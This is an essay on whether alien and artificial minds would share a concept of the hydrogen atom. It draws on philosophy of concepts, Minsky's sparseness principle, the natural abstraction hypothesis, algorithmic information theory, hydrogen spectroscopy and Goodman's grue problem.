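# Would Any Mind Discover Hydrogen? Shared and Unshared Concepts in Alien and Artificial Minds

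## Minds, concepts and hydrogen

Philosophers of mind and of science, and more recently machine learning researchers, ask whether minds that arose separately would describe the physical world with the same concepts. The question applies to any intelligent life on other planets and to artificial systems, which share our planet but not our bodies or ancestry. The hydrogen atom is a convenient test case because hydrogen is the most common element in the universe and has the simplest atom. If nearly all minds share any concept from physics, this one is a good candidate. The test is whether a mind that shares our universe but not our ancestry would have a concept corresponding to "hydrogen atom".

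The same facts hold for every mind in the universe. Paul Graham's essay *Alien Truth* (2022) points out that a carbon atom would have the same mass on an alien planet as on ours. But the aliens might not have a concept of carbon atoms, or divide matter into atoms at all. Physical forces and chemical stimuli surround every wild animal, yet the philosopher Susana Monsó (2019) notes in *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death* that animals probably have no concept of either.

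Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, gave a reason to expect more agreement than this. *Communication with Alien Intelligence* proposes the "sparseness principle" that when relatively simple processes produce two similar things, those things tend to be identical. On this view, simple ideas have few others similar to them, so minds that search among simple processes will repeatedly find the same ones. Minsky used the principle to explain why people agree so perfectly about arithmetic, and suggested that it may apply to aliens too. A particular kind of atom is very different from a sum, and whether the reasoning extends to it depends on what one means by a mind and by a concept.

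### Four definitions

Here, a *mind* is any system that takes in evidence and uses it to predict or act, whether it evolved or was engineered. It need not have language or consciousness. People, crows and chess programs are all minds. A bacterium that senses acid and swims away is also a mind, though a minimal one.

A *world model* is whatever inside a mind lets it predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. Some minds may not have one. In a series of posts on decision theory, srconstantin (2015) describes an agent that does more of what brings reward and less of what brings punishment. It acts on evidence without predicting anything. srconstantin sets this agent aside because it is much simpler than a human being or an interesting computer program. But since concepts are parts of a world model, it shows that an agent can act successfully without having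 any concepts.

A *concept* is a reusable part of a mind's model that groups cases and that the mind uses to predict or act on them. The essay *Unnatural Categories* gives the toy example of "bleggs", a class of purple, egg-shaped, furred, flexible objects. Someone who sees that an object is purple and egg-shaped can predict that it will bend, but only if they have already grouped such objects together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines concepts more narrowly, as recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thought. The wider definition leaves out consciousness because nobody can yet say whether a neural network or an alien would be conscious, and the question about hydrogen can be studied without settling that.

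Last, a *latent variable* is a quantity that a mind does not observe directly but posits to explain what it does observe. For example, a doctor sees a runny nose and posits a virus. Forming concepts is closely related to positing latent variables. *Condensation*, an introduction to a mathematical theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, presents that theory as an account of how to posit latent variables. Hydrogen atoms are latent for nearly everyone who has ever thought about them. An astronomer sees a red line in the spectrum of a star. A chemist burns a gas and finds water on the cold glass above the flame. Neither sees an atom, but both can posit hydrogen atoms to explain what they see.

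### What a hydrogen atom is

A hydrogen atom consists of one proton and one electron. The proton has a positive charge, and the electron, which is about 1,800 times lighter, has an equal negative charge. The attraction between them holds the atom together. The number of protons in the nucleus determines which element an atom is, and atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes. The isotopes of hydrogen include ordinary hydrogen, which has no neutrons, deuterium, which has one, and tritium, which has two. When an ordinary hydrogen atom loses its electron, it becomes a hydrogen ion, which is a bare proton. Biologists therefore use "proton" and "hydrogen ion" interchangeably. The pH scale measures the concentration of these ions, and lower numbers mean more acid.

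In everyday speech "hydrogen" can mean the atom, the element or the gas. The atom is a single object. The element is all matter whose nuclei contain exactly one proton, including the hydrogen in water, sugar and oil. The gas is a light, flammable substance whose molecules each contain two hydrogen atoms. A mind could have any of these concepts without the others. Henry Cavendish described the gas in 1766, more than a century before physicists discovered the electron or the proton. A chemist who believed that matter is continuous could still track the element by weight from one reaction to the next. A mind that knew matter only through starlight might know the atom well from the colours it absorbs but never come across the gas.

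### Bacteria, protons and grades of having a concept

A mind can have a concept at one of three grades. At the least demanding, *tracking*, some internal state of the mind rises and falls with the thing. At the next, the mind has a *separate variable*, a part that stands for the thing and that it reuses across different tasks. At the most demanding, the mind has an *explicit theory* of what the thing is and why it behaves as it does. Bacteria are a hard case for the concept of a proton, because they depend on protons for almost everything they do.

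*Energetics and Ecological Implications of Bacterial Electron Transport Chains* describes how this works. Protein complexes in the cell's membrane take energy from reduced molecules, which the cell gets from its food, and use it to pump protons out. The protons then flow back in through a rotating enzyme, ATP synthase, which uses the flow to make ATP, the molecule that powers much of the cell's other work. Peter Mitchell proposed this mechanism and won a Nobel Prize for it. Mitchell's equation for the stored energy, which *The Proton in Biochemistry* sets out, comes to this when one writes it as a voltage:

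Δp = Δψ − (2.3 k_B T / e) × (pH inside − pH outside)

Here Δψ is the voltage across the membrane. The other term is the contribution from the difference in proton concentration, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and e is the charge of a proton. For the gut bacterium *E. coli* growing at pH 7 and 24 °C, *A Delicate Nanoscale Motor Made by Nature* (Xue, Ma and colleagues, 2015) gives about −120 millivolts for the electrical part and −50 for the concentration part, for a total of about −170. The minus sign means that protons tend to flow inward. This flow also turns the cell's flagella, the helical filaments that push it through water, at up to about 300 revolutions a second.

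A cell can use protons without representing them, just as a watermill runs on water without having a concept of it. But *E. coli* also senses acidity. One of its receptors, Tar, drives it toward acid and another, Tsr, drives it away. According to *Systematic mapping of chemoreceptor specificities for Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, the two together bring the cell to an intermediate pH. The state of these receptors changes with the concentration of protons outside, so the cell is tracking protons, which are the nuclei of hydrogen atoms.

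The cell's receptors alter how much of a small protein, CheY, carries a phosphate group. That amount, as Xue and colleagues explain, sets how the motor turns, and so how often the cell breaks off its run and tumbles onto a new heading. Receptors for other chemicals act on the same protein, so the signal that reaches the motor doesn't indicate whether protons or something else made a place good or bad for the cell. ATP synthase runs directly on the voltage and the proton concentration difference across the membrane, without input from the receptors. Nothing in these mechanisms amounts to a state that stands for protons and is used both to steer the cell and to make ATP.

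The cell also responds to a voltage and an average acidity rather than to individual protons. The number of free hydrogen ions inside it is 10^(−pH) × N_A × V, where N_A is Avogadro's number and V is the cell's volume in litres. *Recording and Simulating Proton-Related Metabolism in Bacterial Cell Suspensions* gives a figure of about 5 for a bacterium with an internal pH of 7.7. *Explicit Tracking of Uncertainty Increases the Power of Quantitative Rule-of-Thumb Reasoning* cites an estimate of about 60 for *E. coli*. The formula's only variables are pH and volume, so the difference must come from the values assumed for them. Both figures are tiny compared with the more than 30,000 charges that generate the membrane voltage.

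Ants are a similar case, with a larger nervous system. They carry their dead out of the nest in response to the oleic acid that dead ants give off, so the behavior need not show that they understand death. In the experiments that Monsó recounts, ants carried out any object with oleic acid on it, including live ants that were moving. Monsó calls this ability discrimination and contrasts it with classification. In classification, different cues can lead to the same response, one cue can lead to different responses, and the animal can in principle discover that it has made a mistake.

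A separate variable provides that flexibility. In *Concepts as Plug & Play Devices*, Nicholas Shea (2022) argues that each concept gives access to a large body of stored information, often by running a simulation in a special-purpose system. Shea's later work, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Concepts at the Interface*, describes concepts as labels in working memory that point to models full of information. A mind with this kind of concept of hydrogen could learn from an explosion that the gas burns, and use the same label later when deciding what to put in an airship. Many philosophers set a stronger requirement, Gareth Evans's "generality constraint", which holds that anyone who can think that birds fly and that fish swim must also be able to think that fish fly.

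The difference between tracking something and representing it as a separate variable also matters for artificial networks. Stephen Wolfram observes in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that training can easily leave a network with millions of "emergent concepts", most of which have no word in any human language. Some of these may be by-products of compression that are useful at only one place in the network. A unit that activated for every molecule containing hydrogen but fed only one calculation would be more like the bacterium's receptor than like a chemist's concept of hydrogen.

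Having a concept does not, however, require an explicit theory. Margolis and Laurence (2003) point out in *Concepts* that people can have the concept of gold without knowing that its atomic number makes it gold, and the concept of the plague without knowing that a bacterium causes it. They add that if people had to know the cause to have the concept, nobody could ever have disagreed about what caused the plague, because the two sides would have been talking about different things. Understanding can also grow gradually. According to Monsó, children take about ten years on average to master the concept of death, and adults credit them with some grasp of it well before that.

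For hydrogen, we should ask whether a mind represents it as a separate variable. Tracking hydrogen is too low a standard, since even bacteria do it. If we required a theory of protons and electrons, no chemist of the early nineteenth century would count as having the concept.

### When two minds share a concept

As a working test, two minds share a concept if they sort the same cases together and draw the same inferences about them, whatever internal code they use. The test is based on one of the main philosophical theories of concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes the view that concepts are abilities, so that having the concept CAT might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Philosophers who instead take concepts to be mental representations or abstract objects can still use the test as evidence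 that a mind has a concept, though not as a definition of having one. On internal code, Christopher Peacocke holds that the same concept can have different mental representations in different individuals. If so, firing nerve cells and numbers in a computer's memory could both represent the concept of hydrogen.

The test needs both inference and reference, the link from a concept to things in the world. Paternoster and a co-author argue that each is necessary for conceptual competence. The ants sort fairly well but infer nothing. A student who has memorised a chapter on hydrogen may infer a great deal but be unable to tell a flask of it from a flask of air. Two minds can also pick out the same object without having the same concept of it. Babylonian astronomers had two concepts of Venus and didn't realise that both referred to one planet, so they could not infer anything about one from a sighting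 of the other.

To apply the test to hydrogen, one would give both minds samples such as water, methane, helium, a gold ring and the light of a star, and see which ones each mind groups together as containing hydrogen. One would then see what each mind expects of a new sample, for instance that it will produce water when it burns or that its atoms weigh about a twelfth as much as carbon's. Heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen, would be a revealing sample, because a mind that consistently left it out would have a concept of only one isotope, close to ours but narrower.

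The test cannot require two minds to make all the same inferences. Someone who hunts birds and someone who keeps them as pets draw on very different information, but plausibly use the same concept of a bird. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science therefore separates a concept from its "conceptions", the information a thinker uses to sort and reason about the thing. A sensible version of the test compares inferences about cases that both minds can encounter, and allows them to share a concept to a greater or lesser degree.

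Daniel Dennett pointed out that a chess computer can be truly described as thinking it should bring its queen out early, even though nothing in its program represents that rule. Behaviour alone can therefore suggest that a system has a concept when no separate variable inside it represents that concept, and ruling this out requires examining the system's internal workings. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about water, two thinkers could be exactly alike internally and yet refer to different substances, because the rivers of their two worlds contain different liquids. This problem does not arise for minds in the same universe, where hydrogen is the same for all of them, but the wider disputes about reference and translation between theories remain.

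### Ways of lacking the concept

A mind may lack a concept because it has never encountered anything that requires it. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives the example of a system that lacks the concept "blue" because of its sensors. A mind may also run out of time to acquire a concept. Peacocke imagines the sun expanding and ending human life before people acquire some concepts they otherwise could have.

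Even a mind that encounters a concept may find no use for it. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of the chess pawn. The concept saves a player a good deal of thinking because it leaves out everything about a piece of wood that is irrelevant to the game, but nobody would think of inventing it without the game. Scientists also drop concepts they have long used. In *Concept Appraisal*, Thorne, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues (2021) cite the concepts of heat and temperature, which replaced an older concept that was less useful because it combined the two. Their experiments found that people reliably agree when they rate concepts on qualities such as how much a thing's category reveals about it.

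Finally, a mind may be unable to learn the concept. *Ontology Identification* describes an imaginary agent with practically unlimited computing power whose only hypotheses are simulations of atomic physics as it was understood in 1900. Real atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics, so none of the agent's hypotheses directly represents its universe. The "carbon atoms" in its best model would not correspond to real carbon atoms, and the same would be true of hydrogen. More data would not help, because the agent cannot consider the right hypothesis.

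What a missing concept proves depends on why it is missing. The claim that all minds have a concept of hydrogen is false, since bacteria lack one. Whether most minds have one depends on how we count the enormous range of possible minds. A more defensible claim is that most capable minds with the relevant evidence would have the concept. A mind without the right senses is not a counterexample, because it lacks the evidence. The agent confined to the physics of 1900 is arguably not one either, because it is powerful but not a capable learner. The claim would be harder to defend against a mind that had the evidence and could learn the concept, but got on perfectly well without it.

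## The argument that most minds would notice hydrogen

The strongest version of the claim is that any mind would necessarily develop a concept of hydrogen. Bacteria are already a counterexample, and there are so many possible minds that no similar claim about all of them is likely to be true. Some minds have a complete design that would fit into a trillion bits, about 125 gigabytes. There are two to the trillionth power strings of that length, a number with about 300 billion digits. A claim about all of those minds has up to that many chances to fail, since a single exception makes it false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has just as many chances to be true. The chances aren't independent, and no mind can have contradictory properties, but almost any consistent mixture of skills and blind spots will exist in some possible mind.

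One can also build exceptions on purpose. *Abstractions are not Natural* claims that, for any abstraction, one can create a system that lacks it by changing the system's senses, constraints or goals. (An abstraction is a short summary of a system that keeps some of the information about it and discards the rest.) For hydrogen, one could take a program that understands chemistry and add a routine that finds and deletes whatever represents hydrogen, and the result would still be a mind, though a strange one.

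The claim that all minds would notice hydrogen is hopeless. The claim that most would is more promising, but it has no meaning until we say how to count minds. Infinitely many possible programs have a concept of hydrogen and infinitely many don't, so we can't find the majority by comparing the two totals. We need a rule that gives each mind a probability of being drawn at random, and the answer depends heavily on which rule we choose.

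### Drawing a mind at random

The crudest rule is to write programs at random. *Communication with Alien Intelligence* describes how Minsky and a student, Daniel Bobrow, tried something close to this with Turing machines, the elementary computers that Alan Turing described in 1936. They listed the machines starting with the simplest and looked at what the first few thousand did. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most soon got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything more interesting all counted in a rudimentary way, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer. None of these machines had anything like a concept of hydrogen. Longer random programs would probably do little better, because most would stop, crash or loop before they ran much of their code.

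Algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces them, suggests weighting programs by shortness. A program of L bits gets a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves its chance of being drawn. This is the same as tossing a coin for each bit and running the result, provided the programming language shows where each program ends. It is a more careful version of the first rule, and short programs that do nothing useful still get most of the weight. Even if we discard everything that isn't a mind, we will still tend to draw very simple systems, such as thermostats.

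The result also depends on the programming language. *Condensation* explains that a general-purpose language is at most a fixed number of bits worse than any rival code, because a program can begin with a decoder for that code. This constant is negligible when compressing a large body of data, but when we draw a single mind, a 1,000-bit decoder can change that mind's weight by a factor of up to 2^1000, or about 10^301. Someone could design a language in which the one-bit program "1" runs a complete chemist, so that half of all the programs drawn would be chemists.

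Favouring short programs does help the case for hydrogen in one way, because it favours programs that use abstractions. *Abstractions are not Natural* illustrates this with a game on a board of 36 squares, each black or white. The player moves a cursor, flips the colour of squares, and at the end scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. A program can play perfectly by listing what to do at each square. A shorter program that plays just as well divides the board into a top half and a bottom half and has one rule for each. Weighting programs by shortness makes the second program more likely than the first.

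Another approach is to keep only competent minds. This can change the answer completely, depending on what they must be competent at. A filter for skill at chess would keep plenty of programs with no use for hydrogen. Minsky used "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve hard problems, like those a species must solve to build spaceships and communicate over long distances. Nearly every mind that passed that test would have a concept of hydrogen, but this would be unsurprising, since building a spaceship takes a good deal of physics and chemistry. A more informative filter would test competence across many tasks that weren't chosen because they involve hydrogen. It would also have to limit memory and computing time, or a mind could pass by looking up every answer in a gigantic table. Any filter has to be applied to some population of minds, so one of the other rules is still needed.

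One way to test whether most minds would notice hydrogen is to draw at random from everything that has evolved. If we count each organism once, the answer is no, because most organisms are bacteria. The answer is still no if we count species, because only one species on Earth has the concept, as far as anyone knows. If we count only lineages that develop science, the answer could well be yes, but Earth provides just one example of such a lineage. All organisms on Earth also share an ancestry, so they are not independent draws.

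Whether a trained network represents hydrogen depends largely on the data and task its engineers choose. A network that recognises faces or filters spam does not need the concept. A large language model can discuss hydrogen at length, but it learned from the writing of people who already had the concept, so it is weak evidence about what a mind would find unaided. A fairer test would be to train many different networks on raw measurements of starlight or chemical reactions and see how many came to represent hydrogen as a separate variable.

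John Wentworth, an independent researcher, holds that a wide variety of minds will settle on roughly the same abstractions. He calls this the *natural abstraction hypothesis* and means it to cover agents under selection pressure, whether evolved or trained. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, the host asked how many agents count as "a lot" and which class they come from. Wentworth answered that the mathematics did not yet address this.

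The claim that most minds would notice hydrogen is therefore false for random programs, organisms, and programs weighted so that shorter ones count more, in any ordinary programming language. It could be both true and interesting for minds that are competent across many tasks.

### Earlier arguments

Minsky's *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) gives two reasons to expect alien minds of roughly this kind to think like us. One is economy. Every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, so it can't treat each situation as new. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of them. A mind that didn't group features into objects would never see the same thing twice, so it could never learn from experience. Minsky concludes that aliens too will have symbols for objects, causes and goals.

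Minsky's other reason is the sparseness principle, and the experiment with Turing machines is the main evidence for it. A machine that almost, but not exactly, counted would have to be much more complicated than the machines that count. A mind that searched through simple processes would therefore almost certainly find ordinary counting first.

According to Minsky, this happens because a small set of rules can have a vast number of consequences. There are relatively few small sets of rules, so most vast collections of consequences don't follow from any of them. That makes it very hard to change one consequence slightly and find a small set of rules that fits the result. Suppose someone tries to remove the number 4 from arithmetic. Two plus two must now equal something else, perhaps 5. But then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once everything is consistent again, only the names of the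 numbers have changed.

Minsky calls the arguments "very weak". They may apply only to minds at a fairly early stage, which still care about survival and about controlling their surroundings, and Minsky expects sparseness to fail for complicated things that can vary in many ways. Applying the arguments to hydrogen raises a further problem. A mind could discover counting without observing anything, by trying out simple programs. If it looked for physics in the same way, it would find the laws of countless imaginary universes, many of them without hydrogen, and it would need evidence to tell which universe it lived in.

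Cocconi and Morrison (1959), in *Searching for Interstellar Communications*, asked what radio frequency another civilization would use to contact us. Searching every frequency for a weak signal is difficult, and the two sides cannot agree on one beforehand. But neutral hydrogen emits radio waves at 1,420 megahertz, a frequency that "must be known to every observer in the universe". Cocconi and Morrison expected any civilization to build sensitive receivers for this frequency early in its development of radio astronomy, and expected senders to foresee this.

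This claim applies only to societies that do radio astronomy, which are a very small subset of minds. It is also about a frequency, and astronomers could map the sky at 1,420 megahertz for years without knowing that atoms emitted the waves, or having any concept of an atom.

A more recent version of the argument, from an online discussion of natural abstractions, uses the example of pressure. One participant suggested that any mind sampled from the space of all minds would very likely arrive at the concept of pressure if it tried to model the world. The participant was unsure what that space would be, but thought pressure was a real feature of the world that minds could discover and exploit. The contrasting example was the point in America with half the population on either side of it, which anyone can define but hardly anyone would find useful.

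One objection is that some minds might want to know something else about a gas, such as where one particular molecule will be in an hour. Neither pressure nor anything else the mind could realistically measure would help with that, because collisions between molecules quickly magnify the smallest error. So a mind with this goal would still have no better summary of the gas than its pressure, volume and temperature. A mind with unusual senses is a more serious problem for the claim, because the best summary depends on what the mind can observe.

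Even if the claim about pressure is right, it doesn't automatically extend to hydrogen. Pressure is a property of an enormous number of molecules together, and a mind could understand it well while believing that gases are continuous. A flask of hydrogen and a flask of helium can have the same pressure, volume and temperature, so those quantities alone don't distinguish the two gases.

### The argument in four premises

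An argument that most competent minds would notice hydrogen has to fill these gaps. It needs four premises:

1. The mind's evidence carries traces of hydrogen.
2. A model with hydrogen in it is shorter or more accurate than one without.
3. Competence across many tasks pushes a mind towards such models.
4. Minds pushed this way arrive at the same variable, and not merely at equal predictions.

Premise 1 is true of a mind if its observations would be detectably different without hydrogen. The mind doesn't have to detect the difference with its original senses. In a reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth points out that people cannot see infrared or radio waves, but came to find them useful abstractions as their capabilities grew. Wentworth adds that the more two minds' senses differ, the more capable they must be before their abstractions converge. A black-and-white camera with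 a prism in front of it can record the dark lines that hydrogen leaves in a star's spectrum, even though it cannot record the colour of starlight. The premise fails for a program that receives only chess positions.

Premise 2 mentions both length and accuracy because a model can always be made more accurate by making it longer, or shorter by making it less accurate. Algorithmic information theory puts both on a single scale. As *Condensation* explains, it adds the length of the decoding program to the length of the compressed data, so memorising the data in the program doesn't reduce the total. A concept of hydrogen makes the program longer and is worth including only if it shortens the rest by more. If the concept adds 10,000 bits and saves a hundredth of a bit per observation, the savings match the added length after a million observations. A mind that makes fewer observations is better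 off without the concept. The choice of language matters less here than it did for drawing minds at random, because the constant stays the same while the data accumulate.

Even if the better model exists, a mind may have no reason to look for it. In the game with 36 squares, suppose the player scores points for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. "Top half" and "bottom half" are now useless, and the player needs "rim" and "middle" instead. A mind with only one task can have abstractions as peculiar as that task. Premise 3 is that a mind with many tasks, or one that can't predict its future tasks, needs a model that works for all of them, and that hydrogen matters to enough of these tasks to belong in the model.

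"Pushes" is a deliberately weak word. Wentworth says in the same exchange that natural abstractions require much less computation than the alternatives, but that a mind doesn't have to use them. A mind with exponentially more computing power could in principle simulate everything at the level of quantum physics instead.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook, but it matters because two minds could make identical predictions about every experiment with hydrogen even if only one of them had a separate variable for it. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth describes an extreme case in which a system encrypts all its inputs and decrypts all its outputs. Its behaviour could be optimal, but anyone who looked inside would find only noise. Favouring short models does not exclude such cases, since the shortest program for some data can be what *Condensation* calls "an incomprehensible mess". Something else has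 to make the variables match. Wentworth proposes selection for strategies that still work when the data change a little, while Eisenstat's theory relies on organising information so that many different questions can be answered efficiently.

If all four premises hold, most minds that are competent across many tasks, have limited resources and have evidence of hydrogen will have a concept of hydrogen that corresponds to ours. The argument doesn't show how many minds meet those conditions, so it doesn't support the claim that most minds overall would have the concept.

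Even this conclusion doesn't follow if each premise is only usually true. Suppose each of the four premises holds for 80 percent of the minds that satisfy the ones before it. Then only about 41 percent of minds (0.8^4) would end up with the concept, which is less than half. If we restrict the claim to minds that have evidence of hydrogen, the first premise holds by definition and the figure rises to 51 percent. For a comfortable majority, the other three premises would each have to hold for about 90 percent of the remaining minds, which gives 73 percent.

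## What makes hydrogen easy to find

The second premise of the argument is that a model that includes hydrogen is shorter or more accurate than one that doesn't. Adding a concept makes a model longer, so the concept has to make up for that by shortening the rest of the model or making it more accurate. The premise is therefore most plausible for things that are common, closely alike and easy to detect.

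### Abundance and likeness

The Big Bang made almost only hydrogen and helium. Aver, Skillman and colleagues (2026), in *The LBT Yp Project IV*, estimated how much of each it made by studying 54 clouds of glowing gas that contain few heavier elements and so have changed little since. They compared the brightness of helium's and hydrogen's spectral lines and calculated that helium originally made up 24.58 percent of ordinary matter by mass, give or take 0.13. Nearly all the rest, about 75 percent, was hydrogen. A helium atom weighs about four times as much as a hydrogen atom, so roughly 92 percent of all atoms were hydrogen. Stars have since fused some of that hydrogen into heavier elements, but it still makes up 74 percent of the mass, according to UNLV's *cosmic composition table*.

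These figures cover only ordinary matter, which according to NASA makes up about 5 percent of the universe. The rest is dark matter and dark energy. Hydrogen is therefore less than 4 percent of the total, and a mind that could detect only gravity would have little reason to single it out. Hydrogen can also be hard to notice nearby, even though it is common in the universe. Earth's air contains less than one part per million of hydrogen gas. Nearly two thirds of the atoms in the oceans are hydrogen, but they are bound in water, which looks and behaves nothing like the gas.

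Hydrogen atoms are also exactly alike. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* points out that nothing above the level of molecules repeats itself exactly. Any two robins differ in weight and plumage, so what a mind learns from one robin is only roughly true of the next. Two ordinary hydrogen atoms in their lowest energy state have the same mass, charge and size, and no experiment could reveal that someone had swapped them. What a mind learns from one applies to the others without correction. Deuterium is a rare exception. The Big Bang left roughly one deuterium atom for every 40,000 ordinary hydrogen atoms.

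### The lines and their formula

When the electron in a hydrogen atom drops from one energy level to a lower one, the atom gives off light, and the gap between the levels determines the wavelength. Four of the resulting lines are visible: a red one at 656.3 nanometres, a blue-green one at 486.1, and two violet ones at 434.0 and 410.2. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula that gives all four to within about one part in 10,000:

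λ = 364.56 × n² / (n² − 4)

Here λ is the wavelength in nanometres and n is 3, 4, 5 or 6. For the red line, n is 3, and 364.56 × 9/5 comes to 656.2. Larger values of n give further lines in the ultraviolet. Johannes Rydberg soon published a more general version:

1/λ = R × (1/m² − 1/n²)

R is about 0.01097 per nanometre, and n can be any whole number larger than m. Setting m to 2 gives Balmer's lines, while 1 gives a series in the ultraviolet and 3 gives one in the infrared.

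If a star is moving away from the observer, all the wavelengths of its light stretch by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. The wavelengths of hydrogen's red and blue-green lines are always in the ratio 27 to 20. A mind could recognise this pattern in stars moving at any speed, even if it had never seen hydrogen at rest.

Hydrogen also emits radio waves with a wavelength of 21 centimetres. The proton and the electron behave like tiny magnets, and the atom has slightly more energy when their spins point the same way. When the electron's spin flips, the atom emits a radio wave at 1,420.40575 megahertz, according to Fermat's Library. An undisturbed atom takes about 11 million years on average to do this, but space contains so much hydrogen that even a small radio telescope can pick up the signal. *Alternative Standard Frequencies for Interstellar Communication* (2017) describes how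 astronomers have used the signal to map the clouds of hydrogen in our galaxy's spiral arms.

### How much the pattern saves

Suppose a mind records the wavelengths of the four visible lines for each of 1,000 stars, at 10 bits a line. These figures are illustrative and ignore noise. If the mind notices no pattern, it needs 4 × 10 × 1,000 = 40,000 bits. If it knows the formula, it needs to record only how far each star's motion has shifted the whole set. That takes 10 bits per star, plus perhaps 100 bits for the formula, for a total of 10,100 bits. The formula saves 30 bits per star, so it shortens the record once there are at least four stars.

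But most of this saving comes from knowing that the lines belong together, not from the formula. Without the formula, the mind could list the four unshifted wavelengths once, for 40 bits, and then record one shift per star. That takes 10,040 bits, slightly fewer than with the formula. The formula takes fewer bits once there are more than ten lines to list. Unlike a list, it also predicts lines that the mind has not yet seen.

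Astronomers measure enough lines for this to matter. Aver and colleagues used more than 15 hydrogen lines and several helium lines. For each cloud, they tried to explain up to 24 measured brightness ratios with nine quantities, including the temperature, the density and the ratio of helium to hydrogen. Their model passed a standard test of fit for 47 of the 54 clouds, where a perfect model would pass for about 51. It also relies on detailed calculations of how brightly each atom shines, but these are the same for every cloud, so they add less complexity per cloud as astronomers observe more clouds.

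### From a pattern to an atom

The star example justifies only a variable for a family of lines. As with the radio line, a mind could use the pattern without knowing that atoms produce it. Balmer found the formula 12 years before the discovery of the electron.

A much more capable mind might get further with the same data. *That Alien Message* describes an unusually intelligent human civilization that receives about four million bits from flickering stars and gradually works out the physics of the universe they came from. The essay claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. But it also says that one more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Even a very capable mind cannot learn about a quantity from data unrelated to it.

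This limit is severe in the star example, where about 10,000 of the bits describe how the stars are moving and only about 40 describe hydrogen. Forty bits can pick out one hypothesis from a trillion, so a mind that already understood quantum mechanics might well consider a light negative charge bound to a heavy positive one. But it could not confirm the details, because the wavelengths would be practically the same if the electron were about 16 times as heavy and both charges were half as large.

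A mind needs other kinds of evidence to get from the pattern to the atom. An electric current through a tube of hydrogen gas produces the same four lines, which connects the pattern in starlight to a substance. One gram of hydrogen combines with about eight grams of oxygen to make water, or with exactly twice as much oxygen to make hydrogen peroxide, and simple ratios like this suggest that matter comes in units. Electric and magnetic fields bend a beam of hydrogen ions by an amount that reveals their charge-to-mass ratio. Fast particles fired at hydrogen mostly pass straight through, but a few bounce off sharply, as they would from something small and heavy.

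A mind could describe each of these results separately, but the concept of the atom shortens its model by connecting them. For example, the mind no longer has to measure R from the lines, because it can calculate R from the electron's mass and charge and a few constants that physics needs anyway. The atomic model also predicts that the wavelength of deuterium's red line is about 0.18 nanometres shorter than that of ordinary hydrogen's, because deuterium's nucleus is twice as heavy. Balmer's formula doesn't include the mass of the nucleus, so it can't predict this difference.

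The second premise is therefore well supported for a mind with several of these kinds of evidence, and much weaker for one with only starlight. Theorems about shared latent variables address the further question of whether two such minds would have to connect the evidence with the same variable.

### Clusters in a space of properties

*The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* offers a more general way to describe what makes some concepts easy to find. It represents each object as a point in a space with one dimension for every property a thing can have, such as mass, volume or colour. Heavier robins are usually larger, so on a graph of mass against volume they lie roughly along a line. In the full space they form a tight cluster close to the sparrows and pigeons, while penguins and ostriches lie further out. On this view, a concept like "bird" marks a crowded region, and a definition only has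 to direct people to the right one. "Feathered flying things" does this well enough, even though penguins don't fly.

In a space of intrinsic properties, ordinary hydrogen atoms in their lowest state all fall on one point. The next element is a clear step away, because a nucleus can have one proton or two but nothing in between. Minds would have much less room to disagree about the boundaries of hydrogen than about those of a bird species, since bird species change gradually into new ones over evolutionary time.

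Most possible groupings don't correspond to any cluster. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* illustrates this with days on which someone might play tennis. If the sky has three possible states, and temperature, humidity and wind have two each, there are 24 kinds of day. Any set of these is a possible concept, so there are 2^24, or about 17 million, possible concepts. With 40 yes-or-no properties, there are about a trillion kinds of object and about two to the trillionth power ways to group them.

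Almost all of these groupings are useless. A typical one has no description shorter than a list of its members, which would take about a trillion bits. Knowing some of its members doesn't help predict whether another object belongs, so a mind would have to check every case. To learn from limited examples, a mind must ignore nearly all groupings in advance. This is an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. The essay recommends drawing simple boundaries around crowded regions. Two minds that did this would have far fewer concepts to choose from, and hydrogen would be an obvious candidate for both.

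### Goodman's objection

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in the 1950s that past observations do not determine which groupings to project into the future. Suppose a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But if all emeralds are grue, the ones first examined after that date will be blue.

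Goodman argued that "grue", whose definition mentions a date, is more complicated than "green" only for people who start with "green" and "blue". He defined "bleen" as blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, and would think "green" was the complicated word. One can do the same with hydrogen by calling an atom "hydrolium" if someone observes it before the year 2100 and it is hydrogen, or if nobody does and it is helium. All the evidence people have about hydrogen is also evidence about hydrolium.

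Clusters alone don't explain what makes hydrogen easy to find, because they depend on which properties the space includes. Pérez Carballo explains in *conceptual evaluation* that if every set of things counts as having a property in common, then any two things share infinitely many properties. A stapler and a raccoon would be as alike as two peas. To say that hydrogen atoms form a cluster and hydrolium atoms don't, we need a reason to include mass and charge and leave out properties like grue.

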